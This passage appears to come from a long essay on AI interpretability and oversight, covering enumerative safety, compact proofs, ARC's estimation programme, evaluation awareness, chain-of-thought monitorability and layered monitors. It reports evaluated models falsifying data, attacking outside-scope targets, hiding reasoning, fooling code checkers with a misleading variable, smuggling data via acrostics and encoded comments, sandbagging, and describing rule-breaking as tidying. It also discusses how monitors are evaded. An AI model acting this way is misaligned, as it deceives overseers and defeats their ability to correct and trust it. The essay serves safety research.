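so a million clean tests give a 95 percent upper bound of about three failures per million uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Getting the bound down to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, and one failure a decade would take about 11 trillion. Even then, the bound would hold only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in use, and if nobody was deliberately looking for prompts that make it fail.

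An explanation of how a model handles one example can reveal more about other inputs than a test of that example can. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, for instance, to correctly predict failures on long lists they hadn't tried. But a claim that a model never does something is a claim about what the model doesn't contain, and an attribution graph explains only one prompt. If researchers traced the assistant's advice on $N$ random prompts and found the same harmless mechanism each time, their upper bound on the share of prompts with some other mechanism would again be $3/N$. At an hour per trace, one person might finish 2,000 in a year, which would give a bound of 1.5 per thousand, 500 times weaker than the bound from a million ordinary tests.

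### Listing every feature

Olah's proposal for moving from examples to claims about what a model will never do is usually called enumerative safety. Researchers would list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. This is attractive because the list is finite and doesn't depend on the prompt. At one minute per feature, checking 30 million features would take about 250 working years, which is expensive but possible. Olah hopes that features will come in families, such as one feature for each word in each language, so that people could check a whole family at once.

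He also suggests that only "deliberate" failures may matter, though he doesn't know how to define them. The distinction could help because a deliberate lie, unlike an honest mistake, presumably requires the model to represent something about the lie, and that representation might be on the list.

Nobody has a complete list of a large model's features, and SAEs trained with different seeds produce different lists. Even a complete list might not be enough, because the danger could lie in a combination of harmless features. Suppose the assistant has a feature for mentions of a newer version, another for the costs of upgrading, and a third for recommending delay. A useful assistant needs all three. It would become dangerous if a connection let the first feature activate the third, with the second used to justify the delay. An inspector who checked the features one at a time would approve all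 three and miss the connection.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes the same objection about neurons. No single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons individually would find no deception even in a deceptive model. He concludes that researchers need pieces that "can't conspire", meaning pieces that are each simple and independent of one another. SAE features are not guaranteed to meet these conditions, and 30 million of them form far too many combinations to check.

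Earlier work by Olah and colleagues offers a possible remedy. They wrote that statements about the behaviour of small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning, and that with enough effort researchers might break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits.

### Proving how often a small model is right

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a very small scale. They trained 151 transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough that a model's accuracy can be completely proved by running it on every one. On average, the models were right 99.92 percent of the time.

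That brute-force proof requires no understanding, but it becomes impractically long as the input grows. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation of the model could shorten it. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the head is choosing between 40 and 39, 40 gets about 77 percent of the attention, and between 40 and 30 it gets practically all of it.

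A first shortcut uses only part of this. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of small numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. For this architecture, Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on all of the sequence's simplified versions, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover (12, 50, 7, 31), for example, they check sequences such as (12, 50, 12, 31) and (7, 50, 7, 31). There are only about 87,000 ways to choose the three numbers. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

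Shorter proofs use the whole explanation. The attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, so a proof can cover many combinations at once and use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. The table gives the average results.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
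| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' real accuracy is 99.92 percent in every row. The lower figures reflect what the proofs leave out, not mistakes by the models.

The refinement in the last row shows how understanding the model improves a bound. Suppose one part of the model adds 0 to the right answer's score when the last number is small and 10 when it is large, while another part adds 10 when it is small and 0 when it is large. The total is always 10. A proof that takes each part's worst case separately can guarantee only 0, because it treats the last number as small for the first part and large for the second. Knowing that both parts depend on the same number makes it possible to rearrange the sum and recover the 10. In the real proofs, such a rearrangement doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

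But this works only where researchers know how the parts fit together. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a single dominant pattern, leaving only a small error. Simplifying each table separately also left small errors, but the researchers didn't know why these errors didn't reinforce one another. Their proof had to allow for the possibility that they would, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guarantee worthless.

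Assuming the worst about unexplained errors quickly inflates their total. Ten thousand errors of size 0.01 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 1 if their signs are random, because they largely cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, a model could be safe without any compact proof that it is. This supports the complexity thesis better than most failed attempts at interpretation do, because the explanation here was good and left little unexplained.

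The method does give researchers a stricter way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for this purpose because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Among the 151 models, those whose attention came closest to the single pattern tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length.

However, compact proofs are still far from showing that a model never fails. The cubic proof guarantees at least 95.3 percent accuracy, which leaves room for errors on nearly 790,000 sequences, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. The method also needs a formal definition of failure, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but very hard for dishonest advice. Finally, the models had no MLPs, so the proofs didn't have to deal with neurons.

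### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. ARC, which funded their project, has made this its main research programme. In the sum above, an estimator would treat the 10,000 errors as independent unless there was a reason not to, and would put the total near 1. This estimate could be wrong, but the unexplained part would no longer outweigh everything else.

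ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates what such estimates could do for rare failures. Imagine a detector that labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each of which is true on one prompt in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Measuring this rate by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ prompts. Someone who knew the structure could measure each of the three conditions separately with about three million. But if one kind of prompt triggered all three conditions at once, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An adequate explanation therefore has to include any such link between the conditions.

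People wouldn't need to understand the explanation. ARC expects it to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, and possibly to be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. On this view, sceptics are right about much of what they say about human understanding, but safety doesn't depend on it.

The algorithm must also never assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs, the available explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on the hundred inputs that the algorithm tries. Treating those inputs as a random sample would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's estimator should instead give $100/2^n$, because nothing known about the network's structure implies that other inputs also produce 1. ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic", though it has no formal definition of the word. The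 rule is meant for models that behave well when observed but might behave differently otherwise.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that this need not cost any accuracy. For every network $M$ there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, that lets an estimator do as well as random testing in the same time. In the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the estimate should satisfy

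$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \times \text{variance of } M\text{'s output}$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of the ordinary sample average. An explanation could just contain the answer to a given question, so the full conjecture requires accuracy across many randomly chosen questions about the same network. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling everywhere will do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

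Its clearest success came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and random inputs from a bell curve. Its algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations one layer at a time, without running any input through the network. For a single neuron this is textbook mathematics. If the neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and it turns negative values into zero, its average activation is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. With many neurons, the algorithm also has to track how they vary together, in pairs and, for greater accuracy, in larger groups.

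Wu and colleagues prove that, when high accuracy is required, the calculation is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to $n$, the number of neurons in each layer. The proof assumes that the neurons apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used a more common function that sets negative values to zero. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. It often took longer to run, because the team hadn't optimised it for real hardware.

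The results on rare events matter more for safety. Random testing with a million inputs reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability of one in a hundred million. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an algorithm with the same computing budget sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30 percent.

However, the method relies on the networks being random and untrained. It starts with bell-curve approximations and corrects for the simplest departures from them, but training can make complicated departures important. For example, an algorithm that tracked only averages and correlations between pairs of variables would miss the exclusive-or completely. ARC proposes to give the estimator "advice" about which complicated patterns to track, and to update the advice at each step of training. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on a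 two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, so much work remains even on models this small.

Random testing is also the weakest alternative. A stronger one is importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to cause the failure and then corrects the estimate for that bias. In ARC's earlier work on rare outputs, methods that extrapolated from a model's activations beat random testing, but importance sampling did better than both. Jacob Hilton says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team then turned to simpler random networks. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for these networks.

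Cryptography is an obstacle here too, because it could make a finished model's behaviour infeasible to work out from its weights. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. Its researchers admit they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to turn structure into advice.

ARC's executive director estimates the programme's chances of success in *Returning to ARC*, a post from the summer of 2026. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He estimates a 10 percent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months. These are one person's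 guesses, but he has every reason to be optimistic about the programme.

### How hard it is to find the right explanation

Compact proofs and ARC's estimates both require someone to find an explanation first. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how hard this is when the explanation is a circuit. In one version, the computer receives an MLP, a single input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within the limit that, running alone, gives the same output on that input as the whole network. This problem is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it, but no known method finds one quickly for every network.

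A safety claim needs a circuit that matches the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding such a circuit belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult, because a single input on which it differs from the network would refute it. They think this gap partly explains why circuits that seem faithful on a set of examples often prove unfaithful on others. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and even when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

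A computer can quickly solve an easier problem, which is to find a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. One way is to remove neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. The result may include many irrelevant neurons, but it is still useful because it identifies a neuron where an intervention will change the circuit's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated tools get interesting results because they solve something like this problem.

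A search may also find several explanations that conflict. Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of A and B in two ways at once. One group of neurons checks for "A without B" or "B without A". Another checks for "at least one" and then rules out "both". If either group alone is enough to produce the right output, each is a perfect circuit on all four possible inputs. A researcher who found one could then publish a complete and faithful explanation that never mentions the other. This is the same problem as the two lamps, except that even testing the circuit on every input wouldn't reveal it.

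Real small networks have this problem in worse forms. Even after researchers settle on one algorithm, it can match several different parts of the same network equally well. The usual test copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, as in the Chinchilla study, and more than one match can get a perfect score.

When two explanations fit the same network, how much their differences matter depends on what they are used for. If both provably match the network on every input, they lead to the same answer about whether it ever fails, and a company can use the simpler one. If researchers have checked them only on examples, the two may agree on all of those and still disagree about an important prompt that wasn't tested. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about both mechanisms in either case, because disabling one would leave the other running.

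The hardness results are about the worst case. Unless every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, no fast tool can always find the smallest circuit in every network, so users should not treat a fast tool's output as complete. The results don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Computers routinely solve large practical instances of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that the single-input version could use the same software, though the every-input version could not. A safety claim also doesn't require the smallest circuit, since a proof that used twice as many neurons as necessary would be just as valid.

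Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have internal structure that makes the search easier, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is largely that existing tools produce inconsistent or unfaithful circuits, which, as with the microprocessor, may be due more to the tools than to the networks.

Developers also have some choice over which networks they need to explain, which worst-case analysis leaves out. They can train a model to be easier to analyse, keep a record of its training as ARC proposes, and decline to deploy it if the proof or estimate isn't good enough. For now, training a model to be easier to analyse takes a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's weight-sparse models show.

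## The argument that interpretability keeps working as models outgrow other oversight

Nobody can yet prove or reliably estimate how often a commercial model will misbehave, so a company with a suspect assistant has to test it, read its reasoning and watch what it does. The argument for the scaling thesis goes roughly like this:

1. As a model becomes more capable, people become less able to judge its outputs.
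2. The model may recognise tests and behave differently in them.
3. Its written reasoning may stop reflecting how it reaches decisions.
4. Its internal computation must still produce its behaviour.
5. So inspecting that computation is the method that remains.

The conclusion is reached by elimination, so it fails if some other method also keeps working, or if inspecting the inside stops working too.

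### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's 2025 essay is the best-known statement of the argument, though he never calls interpretability the only option. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix any problems they found, and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked.

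In April 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race, and suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. But if AI that capable arrives that early, interpretability will be at least three years too late, and a two-year lead won't be enough. Amodei doesn't think the race is all-or-nothing, because each advance helps diagnose some problems.

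AI has advanced about as fast as he feared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it so that a computer can check every step.

Interpretability's progress is harder to judge. Anthropic wanted it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is one month away if that means the start of the year and thirteen months away if it means the end. The company now uses internal readouts when it audits new models, but its interpretability team has moved away from full decomposition. Confirming that the goal had been met would also be hard, because nobody can tell whether a tool detects most problems without knowing how many it missed.

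### Judging the work of a more capable model

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the developer's published account of the model's abilities and risks. Teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

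The graders found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the work, such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations. So experts can still judge these outputs, but doing so takes increasing effort. A reviewer who trusted nothing and redid a report from scratch would need three weeks.

How much this matters depends on the kind of work. A computer can check a formalised proof, so nobody has to follow the proof to know that it is valid, but no such checker exists for advice to postpone an upgrade. Deliberately poor work, known as sandbagging, is even harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that we can't tell from a model's actions alone whether it did badly on purpose or wasn't capable of doing better.

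### Recognising tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Partly for that reason, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

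The recent measurements of test recognition all show an increase:

| What researchers measured | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning mentions a test, in Apollo's environments | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Written reasoning mentions a test, in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Internal readouts link test recognition to a choice, in Anthropic's audits | Claude Opus 5.5: 36% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |

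For the simulated coding work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' real conversations with its coding tool and had each model write the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a drop of 53 percent. To check whether the drop occurred because the models recognised they were being tested, OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check could not exclude tasks on which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

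Anthropic's figures also cover suspicions of being tested that the model doesn't write down. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's recognition of a test to something it chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse. The objection is fair, because recognising a test does no harm to the result if the model behaves as it would have anyway, and a judge model's opinion that two things are connected doesn't prove that one caused the other. One way to test for causation is to suppress the recognition by steering and see whether the behaviour changes.

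Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled this out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the 60 runs are weak evidence about what it would do outside a test. But the institute adds that in real incidents, other companies' models have wrongly said their surroundings were simulated before taking actions of this kind.

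### How much written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for having an automated monitor read this reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Developers reward the model for a good final result and mostly don't reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so the reasoning may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The model also probably has to write down intermediate steps on hard problems, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token.

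Monitoring a model's written reasoning therefore works best when the model needs that reasoning and can't easily tailor it to whoever is reading. In March 2026, six months before the company released Astra, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring.

OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning by combining exam questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Short chains of reasoning are easier to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was asked which official was called the "masked man on the white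 horse" and told to think about anything else. In its reasoning, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can answer a trivia question from memory. Given a physics problem and an instruction to alternate capital and small letters, Astra followed the instruction but still wrote out the calculation, which any monitor could have read. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside text about something else.

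So a lot depends on how much a model can do without writing anything, and this has changed too. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can manage without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. If an act of sabotage needs 20 minutes of human thought, a model that can do only five minutes' worth without writing has to put some of the plan where a monitor can see it. After a tenfold increase, to 50 minutes, it would no longer have to. Lindsey's similar report about Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that this isn't unique to OpenAI.

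Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed a more direct measure. In one kind of test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change influenced the answer. The score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. It remained on one set of health questions, where the added information shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

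OpenAI also told the models to secretly sabotage its own code while doing an ordinary task. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning, but monitors with access to its actions did much better. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests like this one, in which the model was following instructions to evade, so it shows Astra's ability to evade monitors rather than its tendency to do so. In one exception, merely learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead Astra to write disproportionately less.

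Anthropic found something similar in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the company started models partway through a task in which small actions had already begun to compromise research. The later of two versions of Mythos Preview carried on in 7 percent of cases, against 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When it carried on, its outputs were also much more likely to depart from its written reasoning.

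Some of the decline may be the developers' own fault. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the system that scored it during training. A model that earns rewards for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Developers can avoid this mistake, but that might not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra's control still rose.

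OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for other causes. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Developers want better prediction and rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so they can't easily give up either. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect proxies. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* considers it very likely that within a year written reasoning will no longer serve the purpose for which companies now use it.

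### Whether the evidence has to be inside

A model's activations determine what it writes, so a plan that affects its behaviour must affect them too. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* illustrates the appeal of this idea. The model used macros in a script that wasn't supposed to contain any, then added a line setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The variable did nothing except, perhaps, mislead an automated checker. The chain of thought didn't mention it, but when Anthropic applied a tool that translates activations into sentences, the output included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

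Such translations can be wrong, but this one fits what the model did. However, a careful reviewer could have found the misleading line in the script without access to the model's internals.

A model's computation must produce its behaviour, but investigators may not find anything in it that they recognise as deceit. A model might overstate its success because training rewarded confident summaries, even if nothing inside it represents a lie. OpenAI noticed similar behaviour in coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule. Sol's outputs tended to acknowledge openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. If Astra also represents the workaround that way internally, a probe for deliberate rule-breaking might miss it, even though the activations would contain the cause of the behaviour.

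### Nanda's reply

In his May 2025 post, Nanda calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds tests of outward behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools also make errors, even on a model that isn't trying to hide anything. He doubts that any current approach will give highly reliable protection against AI far more intelligent than people (his rough standard is a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe), although he hedges about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

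He also argues that a failure to find deception doesn't show that there isn't any. How far this matters depends on how often the search would succeed. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its assistant has a hidden goal. It scans the assistant with a tool that never raises false alarms and would find such a goal 80 percent of the time. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

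$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

If the tool succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, but if it succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 7 percent. So a clean scan gives some reassurance, but nobody knows how often the tool succeeds. Researchers can measure how often they find deliberately planted flaws, as in Anthropic's exercise with competing teams, but a goal that arose during ordinary training might be much harder to find.

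A commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could get round this by running only the part they understood, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda's main worry was that 99.9 percent is out of reach, and another commenter said that existing explanations cover at most 20 to 50 percent of the tiny pieces of models they describe. Nanda also replied that even the understood part might be a long tail of small rules that each make sense alone but combine unpredictably.

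These objections give good reasons to doubt that interpretability is reliable, so they defeat the claim that it is the only reliable way to oversee advanced AI. They don't refute the claim that other methods are getting weaker, and the evidence for that has grown since Nanda wrote. In 2025 he thought that monitoring the chain of thought was more promising than interpretability for making early powerful systems safe. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI replied that monitoring probably wouldn't work on the systems that matter most, which might reason in a form that people can't read. Astra still reasons in ordinary language, but the trend supports the researcher's view.

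The other half of the scaling thesis is that internal methods hold up better over the same period. OpenAI showed that written reasoning had become less revealing by running the same tests on Sol and Astra. A fair comparison would likewise apply the same tests to probes and internal readouts, using successive models whose hidden behaviour the researchers already knew. A rise in the number of problems that Anthropic's readouts detect doesn't settle this, because the models could have more problems.

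### Monitors that make different mistakes

Nanda would use interpretability as one layer of protection among several. To see what another layer adds, suppose an assistant gives 1,000 harmful replies and two monitors check each one. The first monitor misses 10 percent and the second misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the second misses a fifth of the 100 replies that got past the first, so together they miss

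$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

or 20 replies. But if the second monitor misses every reply that the first one missed, all 100 get through, and the company has gained nothing by adding it.

The two monitors' errors will often be only partly independent. Suppose that 50 of the replies are disguised well enough to get past both monitors, and that errors on the other 950 are independent. The first monitor misses 50 of these 950 and the second misses 150, so both miss about 8. In total, 58 harmful replies get through, nearly three times as many as simple multiplication would give.

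The company now has to choose a third monitor. One candidate reads the text, like the other two. It misses only 10 percent of harmful replies, but these include all 50 of the well-disguised ones. The other candidate is a probe on the model's activations. It misses half of all harmful replies, but its errors don't depend on how well the text is disguised. At least 50 harmful replies get past all three monitors if the company adds the text monitor, compared with about 29 if it adds the probe. The probe is the better choice, even though it is less accurate on its own, because it makes different mistakes from the two existing monitors.

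This seems a stronger reason to pursue interpretability than the claim that nothing else will work, since it doesn't require the tools to be reliable. But their errors must be at least partly independent of other monitors' errors, which isn't guaranteed. If the company trains its probe on examples that a text monitor labelled, the probe may miss the same cases the text monitor misses. Extra monitors also add false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless replies, independently, reviewers have to look at almost 20,000 of every million harmless replies.

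The claims in a safety case can also share errors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on several claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably be able to mitigate catastrophic harm. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If it is, several of the claims could weaken together, because the tests behind them would have the same fault.

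### Other methods that might scale

The main alternative to interpretability is to have AI systems evaluate each other's outputs. Defenders argue that the evaluators improve along with the models they check, and that checking work is often easier than doing it. OpenAI already uses this approach. In its monitoring tests, GPT-5.6 Sol checked Astra's work, and the company now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools.

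Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, the opposite of the trend for written reasoning. Some of the improvement was real, since Astra's final answers on the health questions acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did. But Astra was also easier to catch because it was worse at hiding information. In a test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuously encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions. A later model could easily be better at hiding information than Astra was.

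OpenAI thinks many highly destructive actions would be obvious to a monitor that saw only the actions. This is an important reason to watch outputs, because a company can stop a model from deleting its backups without knowing why the model is doing it. Watching outputs helps much less with subtle harm, such as safety research that is slightly worse than the model could have produced. If the evaluator and the model have similar training, they may also share blind spots.

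Nanda suggests several other tests that don't require access to a model's internals. Testers could edit the chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested. They could also question many copies of the model separately and look for contradictions, or set traps that tempt the model to misbehave. These tests take little effort to try, but editing the chain of thought will work less well if models come to depend less on what they write. AI control researchers often assume that they can't trust anything a model says or writes, and rely instead on limiting what it can do.

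A company could also try to train the model to be trustworthy. OpenAI considers this its main protection and monitoring an additional one. But it still has to check whether the training worked, which is harder when models write down less of their reasoning. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less revealing than Sol's, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

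OpenAI says it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is studying training methods that would keep written reasoning candid. It names confessions, in which a model reports its own misconduct, and activation monitoring as possible alternatives.

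## Using AI to do the interpreting

Developers like having AI systems check each other's outputs because the checkers improve along with the models. Interpretability could benefit in the same way if AI did the interpreting. Nanda allowed for this when he qualified his doubts by mentioning large numbers of AI researchers. OpenAI had made the argument two years earlier, when it used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model. The company expected the method to keep pace with AI development, because more intelligent models would write better explanations.

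But the models being interpreted are also becoming more capable, so the argument works only if AI interpreters improve faster than those models become harder to interpret.

### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a loop that many later systems have adapted:

1. Software runs the subject model on a large body of text and collects the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.
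2. An explainer model reads some of these passages, with the activations marked, and writes a short description, such as "references to deadlines".
3. A simulator model, which sees the description but not the activations, guesses how strongly the neuron activates on each token of some test passages.
4. Software calculates the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the guess, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are their averages, the score is

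$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The score depends heavily on the test passages. For example, Gao and colleagues' "don't stop" feature has the overly broad label "stop". A test might consist of 20 passages that activate the feature, each containing "stop" once, and a few random passages without the word. A simulator that guesses 10 on every "stop" and 0 elsewhere could then score a perfect 1. Adding 20 passages in which "stop" follows some other word would lower the score to about 0.7. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, pointed out this bias towards broad descriptions. Random passages seldom expose it because they rarely contain text that fits the label but doesn't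 activate the feature.

The 2023 results were poor. OpenAI described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. More capable explainer models got higher scores, as OpenAI had predicted, though even GPT-4 did worse than people. Scores also fell as the subject model grew, and fell steeply according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a university course page. This first project didn't settle which of the two trends was faster.

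A year later, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in a much more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Their explainer wrote 25 candidates for each description, and they kept the one with the highest simulator score. The candidates for one neuron show why this helps. "Mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Anyone who had looked only at a passage containing "stable" might have accepted the first description, which reads better.

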